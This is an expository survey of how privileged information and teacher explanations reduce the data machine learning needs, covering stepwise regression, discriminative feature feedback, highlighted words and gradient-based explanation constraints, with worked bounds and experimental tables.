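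### A route that bypasses the intermediate measurement

If X₁ also affects the outcome in a way that the second examination does not measure, so that Y contains an extra 0.2·X₁, the true slope is 1.2. Half the variance of X₂ comes from X₁, so the slope of the second regression includes half of the direct effect and tends to 1.1. The product of the links also tends to 1.1, and more data will not remove the error of 0.1.

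The stepwise estimator now has a squared error of about 0.01 + 1.7/n, compared with 2/n for direct regression. Direct regression is therefore better beyond roughly 30 records, or beyond about 4,800 if the extra effect is only 0.02. In a simulation with 25 variables and ten time steps, Karlsson and colleagues likewise found that the stepwise estimator tolerated a small direct effect but lost accuracy as the effect grew.

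The training records contain all three variables, so the learner can test for a bypass by fitting Y to X₁ and X₂ together. The estimated direct effect has a variance of about 2/n, so it takes 200 records for an effect of 0.2 to be two standard errors from zero. Between 30 and 200 records, the stepwise estimator is already worse than the direct one, but the test will often miss the bypass. Keeping X₁ in the second regression as a precaution removes the bias, but it also makes the stepwise estimate identical to the direct estimate.

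### Why an unrelated feature would not help

The gain therefore comes from knowing that X₁ adds no information about Y once X₂ is known. A random number in place of X₂ would lack this property. Both fitted links would tend to zero, and the rule would predict the average outcome for everyone.

Cheikhi and Russo (2023), in *On the Statistical Benefits of Temporal Difference Learning*, measure how much data the assumption saves when there are finitely many states. In their example, a company shows each visitor one of 100 versions of a web page. Some visitors click through to a shared checkout page, and a few of those buy. The direct method estimates each version's sales rate from its own visitors. Temporal difference learning estimates the purchase rate at the checkout using visitors from all 100 versions, then multiplies it by each version's click rate. If 10% of visitors click and 10% of those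 buy, temporal difference learning needs a tenth as many visitors for the same precision.

Cheikhi and Russo proved that in large samples the ratio of the two squared errors is a weighted average over the states that can follow a given starting point. Each state contributes the fraction of its traffic that came through that starting point, which is 1/100 for the checkout. The gain vanishes if the state also records which version the visitor saw, because no two versions then share a checkout. If the version influences purchases at the checkout, the pooled estimate is biased. Cheikhi and Russo leave open how a learner should choose how much of the past to keep.

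*Estimating Treatment Effects with Observed Confounders and Mediators* (Gupta, Lipton and Childers, 2020) studies linear Gaussian models in which a treatment acts through an observed intermediate variable, and an observed third variable affects both treatment and outcome. One estimator relies on the intermediate variable and another adjusts for the third variable. Either can outperform the other by an unbounded factor, but an estimator that combines all the variables outperforms both.

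Intermediate states can also help a learner that has to keep making decisions while it waits for outcomes. In *Delayed Bandits* (2023), a learner repeatedly chooses an action, sees the resulting state, and finds out the loss only after a delay. Seeing the states helps if each state's losses are drawn from a fixed distribution and there are fewer states than rounds of delay. It does not improve the worst-case guarantee if an adversary decides how states lead to losses. *Pooling and Drift in Delayed Bandits* (2026) develops pooling for this problem, using one late outcome to update the estimate for every action that could have produced the observed state.

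### Air quality, Alzheimer's disease and myeloma

Karlsson and colleagues tested the stepwise estimator on three real datasets, where its assumptions may not hold. In the first, the learner predicted the concentration of fine particles in five Chinese cities from current weather and pollution, with later measurements as the privileged information. The table gives R² with 200 training examples, averaged over 200 runs. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than always predicting the average.

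| City | 6 hours ahead: direct | 6 hours ahead: stepwise | 12 hours ahead: direct | 12 hours ahead: stepwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| Shanghai | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| Shenyang | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Chengdu | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.42 |
| Guangzhou | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.07 | 0.05 |

At 12 hours the stepwise estimator did worse than the direct one in two cities. In the 24-hour forecast that Karlsson and colleagues discuss, it did worse at every sample size, and adding more intermediate measurements did not help. They suggest that errors in the assumed dynamics build up over more steps. One remedy is to distil a student from the stepwise estimator. They prove that this gives a weighted average of the stepwise and direct estimates, which can beat both when the assumptions fail if the weight is well chosen.

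The second dataset comes from a long-running study of Alzheimer's disease. The learner predicted a patient's score on a cognitive test at 48 months, and the privileged information came from follow-ups at 12, 24 and 36 months. The last column shows results for a variant that assumes the same link between each pair of successive examinations. The theorem does not cover this variant. The figures are again R².

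| Patients | Direct | Stepwise | Stepwise, same link throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | −0.02 | 0.25 | 0.39 |
| 120 | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| 140 | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| 160 | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| 200 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| 220 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.50 |

The stepwise estimator did as well with 140 patients as direct regression did with 200, and the variant did better with 120 than direct regression with 220. The gap between the stepwise and direct methods narrowed from 0.27 to 0.04 as the training set grew.

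The results for the smallest samples probably exaggerate the benefit. With 80 patients, direct regression did worse than predicting the average score for everyone, a sign of severe overfitting. Regularisation is the usual remedy and needs no privileged information, but neither method used it. A second task, predicting whether the patient would have an Alzheimer's diagnosis, is a fairer test because the direct model was a regularised logistic regression. The performance measure was the probability that the model ranks a random patient with the diagnosis above one without it. The stepwise method reached 0.91 with 120 patients and the direct method with 200, so the stepwise method still needed about 40% fewer patients.

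The third dataset was a registry of 1,143 patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. One task was to predict whether the disease would progress within 18 months, with 103 early and 314 late cases. The other was to predict the response to treatment, with 149 patients whose disease progressed and 181 whose did not. The stepwise estimator improved on the direct model in both tasks. The single-link variant did not, perhaps because the disease develops differently under successive treatments.

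Intermediate measurements take little extra work when a hospital collects them anyway, but the stepwise method was applied only to complete series. Of the more than 2,000 participants in the Alzheimer's study, 502 had usable records. Some of the others may have missed a follow-up but had a baseline and an outcome, and direct regression could have used their data.

### Nonlinear representations

*Efficient learning of nonlinear prediction models with time-series privileged information* (Jung and Johansson, 2022) extends the theorem to measurements that are nonlinear functions of a hidden state. The hidden states form a Gaussian-linear chain, and the learner sees only functions of them, such as the square and the sign of each hidden number. If the learner has a representation that recovers the hidden state up to an invertible linear change of coordinates, the stepwise estimator applied to that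 representation is still never worse on average than direct regression on the same representation.

The guarantee remains true but becomes empty when the representation has too many features. Let K_t be the matrix of similarities between the n training examples at step t, computed from their features. The stepwise rule gives the training examples the weights

K₁⁺(K₂K₂⁺)⋯(K_TK_T⁺)Y,

where K⁺ is the pseudo-inverse. If every K_t is invertible, each bracket is the identity matrix, and only the direct solution K₁⁻¹Y remains. This happens when there are at least as many independent features as examples, because each step then fits the training data perfectly and leaves no noise to average out. Gaussian kernels, a popular choice for nonlinear regression, always have this problem when the examples are distinct.

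Jung and Johansson therefore used a limited number of random nonlinear features, between 5% and 80% of the number of examples. They proved that a method of this kind can learn any continuous function from enough noise-free data. They did not prove that it needs fewer examples than direct regression. A poor representation adds bias at every step, and in the worst case the bias grows exponentially with the number of steps.

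In the experiments, random features with the stepwise estimator beat the same features with direct regression on almost all tasks and sample sizes. The tasks included forecasting motorway traffic and the cognitive scores from the Alzheimer's study, where nonlinear models did not generally help. The privileged information lowered the variance in every experiment. But with squares and signs as inputs, the linear stepwise estimator was worse than direct linear regression, because the extra bias outweighed the lower variance.

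Jung and Johansson also trained neural networks to find the representation. A network trained to predict each next representation, and the outcome only from the last one, did poorly. It could make its representations easy to predict by leaving out information about the outcome. In tests on tabular data and synthetic images, networks that learned to predict the outcome from the measurements at every time step did better than ordinary ones, even without modelling the links. This is probably because each outcome then serves as a label for several sets of measurements, which all train the same representation. Their theorem does not cover this mechanism.

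Distillation showed a similar pattern in a later test on medical notes. In *Improving Text-based Early Prediction by Distillation from Privileged Time-Series Text* (2023), models made predictions from early notes, with later notes as the privileged information. With 10% of the training data, the method significantly improved predictions of death in hospital, length of stay and diagnostic group. The improvement over the baseline gradually disappeared as the training set grew.

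## Explanations that name a distinguishing feature

A person who corrects a learner can respond to its particular mistake and point out what it overlooked, whereas a hospital's follow-up records stay the same whatever the learner predicts. In *Learning from discriminative feature feedback*, Dasgupta, Dey and colleagues (2018) turned this kind of correction into a formal protocol. They proved that, under one assumption, the learner makes a limited number of mistakes, however many features there are.

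### The protocol

Examples arrive one at a time, and each round goes as follows:

1. The learner predicts a label for the new example and shows an earlier example with that label as its reason.
2. If the prediction is right, the teacher gives no feedback.
3. If it is wrong, the teacher gives the correct label and names a feature that is true of the new example and false of the one the learner showed.

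In one illustration, the learner mistakes a seahorse for a mammal because it resembles a horse. The teacher replies that it is a fish and names the feature "lives in water". This feature separates a group of fish that includes seahorses from a group of mammals that includes horses, though it does not separate all fish from all mammals.

For their guarantee, Dasgupta and colleagues assume that m such groups, which later papers call components, cover all possible examples, and that all the examples in a component have the same label. The learner does not know the components. For any two components with different labels, some single feature must be true of every example in one and false of every example in the other. The teacher has to name such a feature, not just any difference between the two animals.

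A decision tree, which sorts examples by a series of yes-or-no questions, always meets this assumption. The examples that reach one leaf form a component, and the feature tested where the paths to two leaves split separates their components.

### Fourteen mistakes on 101 animals

The learner keeps a list of rules, each with some conditions, a label and a stored example. If a new example meets all the conditions of a rule, the learner predicts that rule's label and shows its stored example. If the prediction is wrong, the learner adds the opposite of the named feature to the rule's conditions. If no rule applies, it predicts the label of the first example it saw. If that prediction is wrong, it starts a new rule with the named feature as its only condition.

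Dasgupta and colleagues ran this on a dataset of 101 animals with 21 features and seven classes. The first example was a frog, so "amphibian" became the default. The table shows six of the 14 mistakes in that run, in order.

| New animal | Prediction | Animal shown | Correct label | Feature named | Change to the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | Amphibian | Frog | Other | No backbone | New rule: no backbone → other |
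| Herring | Amphibian | Frog | Fish | No legs | New rule: no legs → fish |
| Sea snake | Fish | Herring | Reptile | No fins | Rule becomes: no legs, fins → fish |
| Termite | Other | Worm | Insect | Six legs | Rule becomes: no backbone, not six legs → other |
| Sea snake | Amphibian | Frog | Reptile | Tail | New rule: tail → reptile |
| Newt | Reptile | Sea snake | Amphibian | Has legs | Rule becomes: tail, no legs → reptile |

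The sea snake appears twice because the first correction only stopped the learner from calling it a fish. In this run a program played the teacher and picked a random feature that differed between the two animals. The experiment did not compare this learner with one that sees only labels.

Each mistake adds exactly one condition to the list, so the number of mistakes equals the number of conditions. Every condition in a rule separates the stored example's component from another one, so the rule covers its entire component. Later examples from that component satisfy the rule and never start another, so the list has at most m rules, one per component. When a rule wrongly covers an example from a different component, the new condition excludes that entire component, so no rule gets more than m conditions. The learner therefore makes at most m² mistakes, or 100 for ten components, even if there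 are infinitely many features. A closer count gives (m−1)², or 81, because the default example's component needs no rule and the first condition of every rule already excludes that component.

No other algorithm can do much better in general. Dasgupta and Sabato constructed a problem in which a coin flip for each pair of components decides which of two features separates them. Each answer from the teacher reveals only one flip, so any learner makes at least m(m−1)/16 mistakes on average.

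### Fewer labels or less computation

These bounds count only mistakes, but the teacher has to check every prediction. If the examples are random, a learner that makes at most M mistakes can stop after log((M+1)/δ)/ε correct predictions in a row, and its error will be at most ε with probability 1−δ. With M = 81 and both ε and δ at 0.1, that is about 67 in a row, and the teacher may have to check roughly 5,500 predictions in total.

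With 1,000 features and two labels, there are at most 4,862·1,000⁹·2¹⁰ decision trees with ten leaves, or about 5 × 10³³, where 4,862 is the number of possible tree shapes. By the formula for finite classes, about 800 labelled examples are enough for a learner that sees only labels but has unlimited computing time to find a good tree. If the learner predicts by majority vote among the trees that fit the labels so far, it makes at most 111 mistakes. For this problem, the protocol does not lower the number of labels guaranteed to be enough, and it lowers the guaranteed limit on mistakes only from 111 to 81.

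Bar Oz and colleagues constructed a problem with infinitely many features, in which each input is an endless list of bits and the label always equals the bit at one fixed position. If the learner sees only labels, an opponent can make every prediction wrong by choosing each input so that infinitely many of the remaining candidate bits are 1 and infinitely many are 0. A learner that also receives distinguishing features makes at most one mistake. It predicts 0 and shows the teacher the all-zero list until it errs, and the only feature the teacher can then name is the bit that determines the label.

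When the number of features is finite, distinguishing features mainly save computation. No computer can go through 5 × 10³³ trees, and the best known method for learning a tree with s leaves over N features from labels alone takes time N^O(log s), which grows faster than any polynomial when s grows with N. *Hardness of Learning Juntas and Decision Trees from Subexponential LWE* (Vardi, 2026) proves that no polynomial-time method can learn trees with up to N leaves this way, even if the learner may output a rule of any form. The proof assumes that a problem about noisy linear equations, on which much of modern cryptography relies, is hard even for algorithms given far more than polynomial time. With distinguishing features, the algorithm above learns such trees after at most N² mistakes and does little computation in each round.

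Dasgupta and colleagues also give a variant for formulas that join AND-clauses with OR. It learns a formula with m clauses of q conditions each after at most m(q+1) mistakes. According to *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025), no efficient learner can output a formula of this kind from labels alone unless the complexity classes NP and RP are equal. This remains true even if the learner can choose inputs and ask for their labels.

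In the published NIPS 2018 reviews of *Learning from discriminative feature feedback*, one reviewer objected that the method seems to shift the whole effort of building the model to the user. The objection is partly right, because the teacher supplies every condition in the finished list. A tree with ten leaves has nine questions, so a teacher who could draw it would need to supply only nine features and ten labels, while the protocol may ask for 81 features. The protocol makes sense for a teacher who can compare two cases but can't write out the whole rule, though that teacher's answers must still fit one consistent set of components.

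### Penguins and platypuses

Some examples will not fit the components, either because the teacher makes a mistake or because the case is odd. Dasgupta and Sabato call these exceptions and mention the penguin and the platypus. A learner could treat an exception as correct and assume more components, but the number needed can be very large. Suppose there are 1,000 features and every example has the label 0, so that one component is enough. If the example whose features are all "no" then gets the label 1, the learner needs at least 1,001 components. Each of the 1,000 examples with exactly one "yes" differs from the exception in a different feature, so no two of them can share a component. The bound of m² rises from 1 to more than a million.

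Their robust algorithm avoids this. With at most k exceptions, of which at most s share a wrong feature, it makes at most

(m+k)((s+1)(m−1)+k+2)

mistakes, or 915 for m = 10 and k = s = 5.

Sabato (2022), in *Improved Robust Algorithms for Learning with Discriminative Feature Feedback*, found a simpler method with a much lower bound. The learner acts on every feature at once, as in the original algorithm, instead of waiting for s more examples to confirm it. It starts each rule without conditions and deletes any rule that reaches m conditions. A rule that no exception has affected never needs more than m−1, so the learner deletes only rules that an exception started or altered. The stated bound is

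m(m−1) + mk,

or 140 for m = 10 and k = 5.

The formula is slightly too low because the proof leaves out the mistakes that start new rules. With one component and one exception, the formula gives a limit of one mistake, but the algorithm can make two. The exception starts a rule with no conditions, so the next ordinary example matches that rule and gets the wrong label. Counting these mistakes raises the limit to m(m−1) + (m+1)k, or 145 in the example, which is still below 915.

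The learner needs to know m but not k. Sabato also gives a version that needs neither, but its bound for the same example is about 460,000 mistakes.

An exception can still cause about m mistakes, because the learner must discard a whole rule. If every component has its own label, the learner can repair the rule instead. When an ordinary example has a rule's label but does not meet its conditions, one of those conditions must be wrong, and the learner removes it. Sabato's randomised algorithm for this case makes at most 2m(m−1) + 6k mistakes on average. For ten components, this bound is lower than the general one once there are more than 18 exceptions. It is an open question whether a learner can limit mistakes to a constant number per exception without unique labels.

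### Exceptions at random

If examples are random and a fraction are exceptions, the number of exceptions grows with the number of rounds. With ten components and an exception rate of 1%, the corrected bound for Sabato's simple method allows a long-run mistake rate of 11%. A second method lowers the mistake rate to the exception rate, which is the best one can hope for in general.

First, the learner picks a random example and predicts that example's label for every later example until it makes a mistake, then records the feature the teacher names. It repeats this many times and keeps the features that come up often. Next, it collects ordinary labels and searches for the list of rules over those features that makes the fewest errors. Finally, it uses that list for all remaining predictions.

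In this method, the explanations reduce an unlimited set of features to a short list, and the learner then learns from labels using only those features. If it already knew which nine of the 1,000 features the ten-leaf tree uses, it would need about 375 labels instead of 800. But finding the features takes additional examples. The number of examples that guarantees a mistake rate within α of the exception rate grows like m⁴/α³, which is ten billion for m = 10 and α = 0.01 even without the constant and logarithmic factors. The search in the second stage is also too slow in general, and Sabato leaves open whether an efficient method exists.

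### Teachers of any kind

Bar Oz and colleagues dropped the assumption about components. In their framework, a teacher can be any combination of a rule that labels examples and a rule that chooses a feature for each pair of examples with different labels. The learner knows a class of possible teachers, just as an ordinary learner knows a hypothesis class.

They define a dimension for such a class through a game. An opponent presents an example, and the learner predicts a label and shows an earlier example as its reason. The opponent then declares the prediction wrong and names a feature. All its answers must be consistent with at least one teacher in the class. The dimension, d, is the largest number of mistakes the opponent can force, and it equals the lowest mistake bound that any deterministic learner can guarantee against a perfect teacher. The Littlestone dimension has the same role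 in ordinary online learning, where the learner gets only labels. The new game is more complicated because the feature depends on which earlier example the learner showed. For the problem with endless lists of bits, the Littlestone dimension is infinite and d is 1.

For any class, a learner whose teacher is wrong in at most k rounds can run the best algorithm for a perfect teacher and restart it whenever it has made d+1 mistakes. With a perfect teacher the algorithm makes at most d mistakes, so each restart means the teacher was wrong at least once since the previous one. There are therefore at most k restarts, and at most (k+1)d + k mistakes in total. For some classes this is nearly the best possible, since Bar Oz and colleagues prove a lower bound of (k+1)d − k − 2. With d = 10 and k = 100, the two bounds are 1,110 and 908. In ordinary online learning, the best bound is k plus a constant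 multiple of (√(kd) + d), which here is 100 plus a constant multiple of about 42.

The proof of the lower bound uses secret sharing, a cryptographic technique that splits a secret into parts so that any d of them reveal it and d−1 reveal nothing. For d = 2, the secret could be the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each part could be another point on the line. In the proof, each feature is one part of the true labelling rule, and parts combine only if the learner showed the same earlier example each time. If that example's label was an exception, all the parts are useless, but the learner can't find this out before it has made d mistakes. For d = 10, exceptions in one round in 40 can force mistakes in more than one in five.

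A fallible teacher can do much less harm in other classes. For the component model with m = 10 and k = 5, the restart method guarantees at most 491 mistakes, while Sabato's algorithm guarantees at most 145. If the named features reveal nothing beyond the label, the problem reduces to ordinary online learning, and the better bound for that setting applies. The dimension therefore does not determine how much harm a fallible teacher can do, and Bar Oz and colleagues leave open what does.

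### Highlighted words

A feature can be useful even if it only makes a label more likely. The word "filibuster" suggests that a document is about politics, whatever the learner would have predicted. In *Learning with feature feedback*, Poulis and Dasgupta (2017) studied teachers who label a document and highlight such words.

In their first model, every document is a mixture of topics, some of which point to a particular label. The document's label comes from one of these predictive topics, chosen at random in proportion to its share of the document. Finding any assignment of labels to topics that is consistent with a set of labelled documents is NP-complete, so nobody expects an efficient method that always works. Highlighted words make the problem easy because the learner can count how often the words for each topic occur with each label, and assign a label to the topic once it has enough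 cases. If there are L labels, and P of the T topics are predictive and equally common, the number of documents needed for each topic grows like P·log(TL).

The proof's constants are large. For a collection with 200 topics and 20 classes, it requires about 680 highlights per topic at δ = 0.05, using the experiments' threshold for matching topics to labels. Even with only one predictive topic per class, the learner would need at least 13,500 documents, more than the 11,293 in the training set. In the experiments, the learner labelled a topic after two highlights.

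Their second method is an SVM that penalises large weights less for highlighted words. If the highlighted words account for 10% of a document's squared length and the penalty on them is a twentieth of the usual one, the main term of the error bound is as small as it would be for an ordinary SVM with about seven times as many documents. The bound improves by a constant factor but does not shrink at a faster rate as documents are added. This result assumes that the teacher has highlighted every word the best classifier uses.

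Poulis and Dasgupta tested these methods on six text collections, with up to 500 labelled documents from each. A program simulated the highlights using words that a separate classifier had found predictive, so the learner also benefited indirectly from the labels used to train that classifier. Highlighting a few predictive words helped on all six collections, but the benefit shrank as labels accumulated. Highlighting words that indicated the right class only about half the time slightly hurt performance once labels were plentiful.

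### Can people name the right feature?

Poulis and Dasgupta also asked five people to label 50 documents from five newsgroups and choose relevant words. The table shows how often a document containing a given word belonged to the class in question, averaged separately over the words people chose and the words they didn't.

| Newsgroup | Chosen words | Other words |
|---|---|---|
| Middle East politics | 0.98 | 0.74 |
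| Medicine | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| Cars | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| Computer graphics | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| Items for sale | 0.63 | 0.76 |

People chose better words in four classes and worse ones in the fifth, where some of them confused advertisements for cars or graphics equipment with posts about those subjects. The task was easier than naming a feature unaided because the interface offered a list of words, although people could add their own. The study measured how predictive the words were, not whether they improved a classifier.

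People asked to name features without comparing examples can fail to name any useful ones. In *Crowdsourcing Feature Discovery via Adaptively Chosen Comparisons*, Zou, Chaudhuri and Kalai (2015) asked ten online workers to tag videos of ten American Sign Language signs, all performed by the same man. The workers produced 33 tags, mostly about his hair, his clothes or the fact that he was gesturing, and no tag distinguished any two signs. When workers instead saw three videos and had to name something that two of them shared, they named useful features. This supports the decision to have the learner show an earlier example.

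People also tend to repeat the most obvious difference. With random sets of three signs, 60% of the answers were about whether the sign used one hand or two. Zou and colleagues therefore skipped any set that a known feature already resolved. If the features form a binary tree, this method finds all M of them with M questions. A fixed set needs at least M²/12 questions for an even chance of finding them all, or M³/24 if people always name the broadest distinction. For 100 features, the adaptive method takes 100 questions, while a fixed set takes at least about 830 or 42,000. Distinguishing-feature feedback has some of the same advantage automatically, because an example that meets a rule agrees with the stored example on every feature in the rule, so the teacher can't name those features again.

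People can therefore often name a difference between examples they see side by side. The mistake bounds also require that the feature separate whole components and that the teacher keep to the same components throughout. Someone who separates a seahorse from a horse by its size has named a real difference, but that feature may wrongly exclude ponies or large fish later.

Estimates of what an explanation costs also differ. Dasgupta and colleagues expect that a teacher who is already correcting a label can name a feature at little extra cost, while Liang, Zou and Yu (2020), in *ALICE*, regard good explanations from experts as expensive. Their system asks an expert how to tell apart the two classes it finds most similar, such as two species of gull. One explanation improved accuracy about as much as 13 to 30 additional labelled images, so it is worth buying if it costs less than 13 labels. But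 the system used only the body part the expert mentioned, such as the bill, and not the difference in its markings. It also needed a detector trained on other data, or additional annotators, to find that part in every training image, which adds to the cost.

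## Explanations that restrict how a model may behave

A teacher can explain one label at a time by naming a distinguishing feature, or can describe how the model should behave, for example by ruling that the background of a photograph must not affect its predictions. The learner can then reject models that break this rule, even if they fit every label. In *Learning with Explanation Constraints*, Pukdee, Sam and colleagues (2023) worked out when such rules reduce the number of labels needed.

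### Constraints on some inputs, labels on others

In their framework, an explanation is a function g(h, x) describing how a model h treats an input x. Their main example is the input gradient, which lists how fast the model's output changes as each feature of x changes. For each x, the teacher supplies a set C(x) of acceptable explanations, and the model meets the constraint at x if g(h, x) belongs to C(x). To rule out the influence of the background, the teacher would include in C(x) only gradients that are zero at every background pixel.

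A model may come close to meeting a constraint, so the framework also uses an explanation loss φ(h, x), which is zero when model h meets the constraint at input x and can be positive otherwise. A model approximately satisfies the constraints if its average explanation loss over random inputs is at most τ. The learner must estimate this average from a sample of inputs, just as it estimates prediction error from a sample of labelled examples. A class of models is EPAC learnable (for "explanation probably approximately correct") if, for any τ and δ, a finite number of inputs is enough to find, with probability at least 1−δ, a model whose average explanation loss is within τ of the lowest in the class.

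The learner receives k inputs with constraints but no labels, and n labelled examples. Among the models whose average explanation loss on the k inputs is at most τ, it picks the one with the lowest training error. With probability at least 1−δ, the error of this model is at most

err(h\*) + 2Rₙ(H′) + 2√(ln(4/δ)/(2n)).

H′ is the set of models whose true average explanation loss is at most τ+η, and h\* is the most accurate model for which that loss is at most τ−η. The margin η depends on k and typically shrinks like 1/√k. Rₙ is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a set of models can fit random labels on n inputs. If the set can fit random labels well, a good fit to real labels is weak evidence that a model will predict well on new inputs.

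The constraints therefore shrink the set of models, and the learner uses the labels to choose one of those that remain. The k inputs need no labels, but a person or a program has to supply the constraints. Pukdee and colleagues suggest that an existing segmentation model could mark the background pixels. The constraints at different inputs must also be related, or the learner can't infer from the sample how the model should behave elsewhere.

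If the most accurate model in the class breaks the constraints, the learner may exclude it. With few labels, this can still be worthwhile because the remaining models are easier to tell apart. With many labels, the complexity term is close to zero even without the constraints, so excluding the most accurate model only adds error.

### One gradient in 1,000 dimensions

Suppose the true rule is y = w·x, with 1,000 weights and no noise. Its gradient with respect to x is w at every input, so one exact gradient gives the learner every weight. A label gives only one linear equation in the weights, so a learner that sees only labels needs 1,000 examples with linearly independent inputs. But the gradient also contains 1,000 numbers, and a teacher who can supply them already knows the rule.

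A more realistic teacher might know only whether each feature raises or lowers the output. A doctor, for example, may know that smoking increases a risk but not by how much. If none of the weights is zero, knowing their signs doesn't reduce the number of labels needed to find the rule exactly. After 999 labels, the rules that still fit form a line through w, and those close to w all have the correct signs.

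Knowing the signs of the weights hardly helps in the worst case for classification either. Rules that predict the sign of w·x in 1,000 dimensions have VC dimension 1,000, and still at least 999 if every weight must be positive. A set of 999 inputs shows this, where the i-th has a 1 in position i, a −1 in the last position and zeros elsewhere. Its score is the i-th weight minus the last one, and positive weights can make each of these differences positive or negative independently. Knowing the signs helps more on average. If the inputs are spread evenly in all directions and the weight vector has a limited length, it reduces the Rademacher complexity by a factor of about √2, so the complexity term reaches the same size with half as many labels.

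A list of irrelevant features can save much more. If the teacher rules out 990 of the 1,000, only ten weights are left, and ten labelled examples are enough. But part of this saving comes from knowing how few features matter. A learner given only the number of relevant features, ten, needs just 11 examples if the inputs are, say, Gaussian, because a wrong set of ten features then has zero probability of fitting all 11 exactly. Finding the right set may require an infeasible search through about 2.6 × 10²³ sets. The list saves this learner one label and that search. With noisy labels it would save more labels, because many wrong sets would fit nearly as well as the right one.

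### Bounds for linear models and small networks

For linear models, Pukdee and colleagues assume that the inputs are uniform on a sphere of radius 1 in d dimensions and that the weight vector has length at most B. Without constraints, the Rademacher complexity is at most B/√n. If the weight vector must lie within an angle τ of a reference vector, their bound is

(B/√n)·(p·sin τ + (1−p)/2), where p = erf(√(d/2)·sin τ)

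and erf is the error function. In 1,000 dimensions with τ = 0.1 radians, or about 6 degrees, the factor in brackets is 0.10. The complexity term then needs only a hundredth as many labels to reach the same size.

However, the constraint doesn't shrink the last term in the error bound. For B = 1, δ = 0.05 and unlimited inputs with constraints, the theorem's bound on excess error falls from 4.7/√n to 3.2/√n, so the number of labels needed falls by only a little more than half. Pukdee and colleagues say a τ of order 1/√n would give the fast rate, but the last term still shrinks at the slow rate.

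The formula also fails for tight constraints. As τ approaches zero, so does p, and the factor approaches ½. In 1,000 dimensions, tightening τ from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the factor from 0.10 to 0.38, even though tightening leaves a smaller set of models, which can't have a higher complexity. The actual factor at 0.01 is about 0.02. The general formula for η is also loose here. By that formula, bringing η down to 0.1 takes more than 2,000 inputs with gradients, but one input is enough for a linear model because its gradient is the same everywhere.

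Their other theorem covers networks with one hidden layer of m units. Each unit computes u·x for a vector u of length 1, replaces negative values with zero, and multiplies the result by a weight. If the absolute values of these weights add up to at most B, the standard bound on the complexity is 2BC/√n, where C limits the typical length of an input. If the network's gradient must be within τ of a reference network's at almost every input, the bound becomes 3τmC/√n. With m = 10, B = 10 and τ = 0.1, this is 15% of the standard bound.

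The constraint is this powerful because each unit contributes to the gradient only on one side of a boundary in the input space. If a unit has a boundary that no unit in the reference network shares, nothing can cancel its contribution, so its weight must be small. Every unit with a large weight must therefore share a reference unit's boundary and nearly match its weight. The proof assumes that inputs occur on every combination of sides of these boundaries. It also uses an explanation loss that is infinite wherever the gradient is off by more than τ. The formula for η assumes bounded losses, so it can't give the number of gradients needed to enforce this constraint.

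### Recovering a network from its gradients

*Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) gives an algorithm that recovers such a network exactly. Its bounds are for queries rather than random labelled examples. In each query, the learner chooses an input and receives the network's exact output and gradient there. For h hidden units and d input dimensions, on the order of h log h queries are enough with high probability if the units' vectors are linearly independent. With outputs alone, the learner needs at least on the order of dh queries.

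The algorithm moves along a random line through the input space. The gradient is constant along the line except for a jump wherever the line crosses a unit's boundary, and the algorithm finds each jump by binary search. The change in the gradient at a jump gives that unit's vector and weight, up to a sign, and the algorithm uses another 2h outputs to determine the signs. The binary search works only because the learner can choose its inputs.

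They also trained copies of networks used in practice. For a single-layer network on handwritten digits, one gradient query replaced 784 output queries. Copying a small convolutional network took 10 gradient queries instead of 1,000 output queries on the digits, and 100 instead of 10,000 on CIFAR-10 photographs. For two larger networks, VGG11 and ResNet-18, the reduction was only about tenfold, although each gradient contains thousands of numbers.

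A company that sells predictions may not want customers to copy its model with so few queries. *SoK* (2026), a survey of privacy attacks that exploit explanations, repeats these query counts and describes a later attack, MEGEX, which uses gradient explanations to copy a model without access to its data.

### Training with unlabelled inputs

The simplest way to use an explanation constraint is to add the explanation loss to the training loss as a penalty. This is slow when the constraint involves gradients, and the trained model may satisfy the constraint only at the k inputs where the learner checked it. Pukdee and colleagues instead alternate between two steps:

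1. Find a teacher model that roughly satisfies the constraints and whose predictions on unlabelled inputs stay close to the current model's.
2. Retrain the current model on the labelled examples and the teacher's predictions for the unlabelled inputs.

In one test, the target was a network with 100 input variables and ten hidden units. The learner had 1,000 unlabelled inputs and the target's exact gradient at 20 others. With few labels, the alternating method had a lower error than the penalty method, ordinary training, or self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions on unlabelled inputs. With enough labels, self-training matched the alternating method without using any explanations. The 20 gradients contain 2,000 numbers, about twice as many as the target network has weights, so they gave the learner a great deal of information about the target.

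They also tested a teacher that requires much less effort on two text-classification tasks, with data from YouTube and Yelp. An expert writes a simple keyword rule, for example that "delicious" in a review suggests a positive opinion. They used the gradient of an approximation to this rule as the constraint on 150 inputs, and included another 500 unlabelled inputs. Averaged over 40 runs, the alternating method was the most accurate for most numbers of labels. It beat self-training, so the unlabelled data alone do not explain the gain. A rule with an arbitrary keyword would have been a useful further control. The expert writes the rule once and a program can apply it to any number of inputs, so the expert's work doesn't grow with the dataset.

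### Highlighted phrases in film reviews

In *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007) measured how many labels explanations saved and how long the explanations took to produce. The task was to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. One of the researchers highlighted the phrases that supported each label, between eight and nine per review on average. For each highlighted phrase, they made a copy of the review without it. They then trained an SVM to score the original at least a fixed margin higher than the copy if the review was positive, and at least that much lower if it was negative. Because the model was linear, this constrained the combined weight of the words in the phrase, including its sign. The SVM could violate the constraint, but incurred a penalty for doing so.

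The table gives the percentage of 200 test reviews that the SVM classified correctly.

| Labelled reviews | No highlights | Highlights on half | Highlights on all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 86.9 | 89.2 | 89.3 |
| 1,600 | 88.5 | 91.7 | 92.2 |

Training on 800 reviews with highlights worked at least as well as training on 1,600 without them, and highlighting only half of the 800 worked almost as well. But the experimenters tuned every method on 1,800 labelled reviews, so the results for 800 depend on more than 800 labels.

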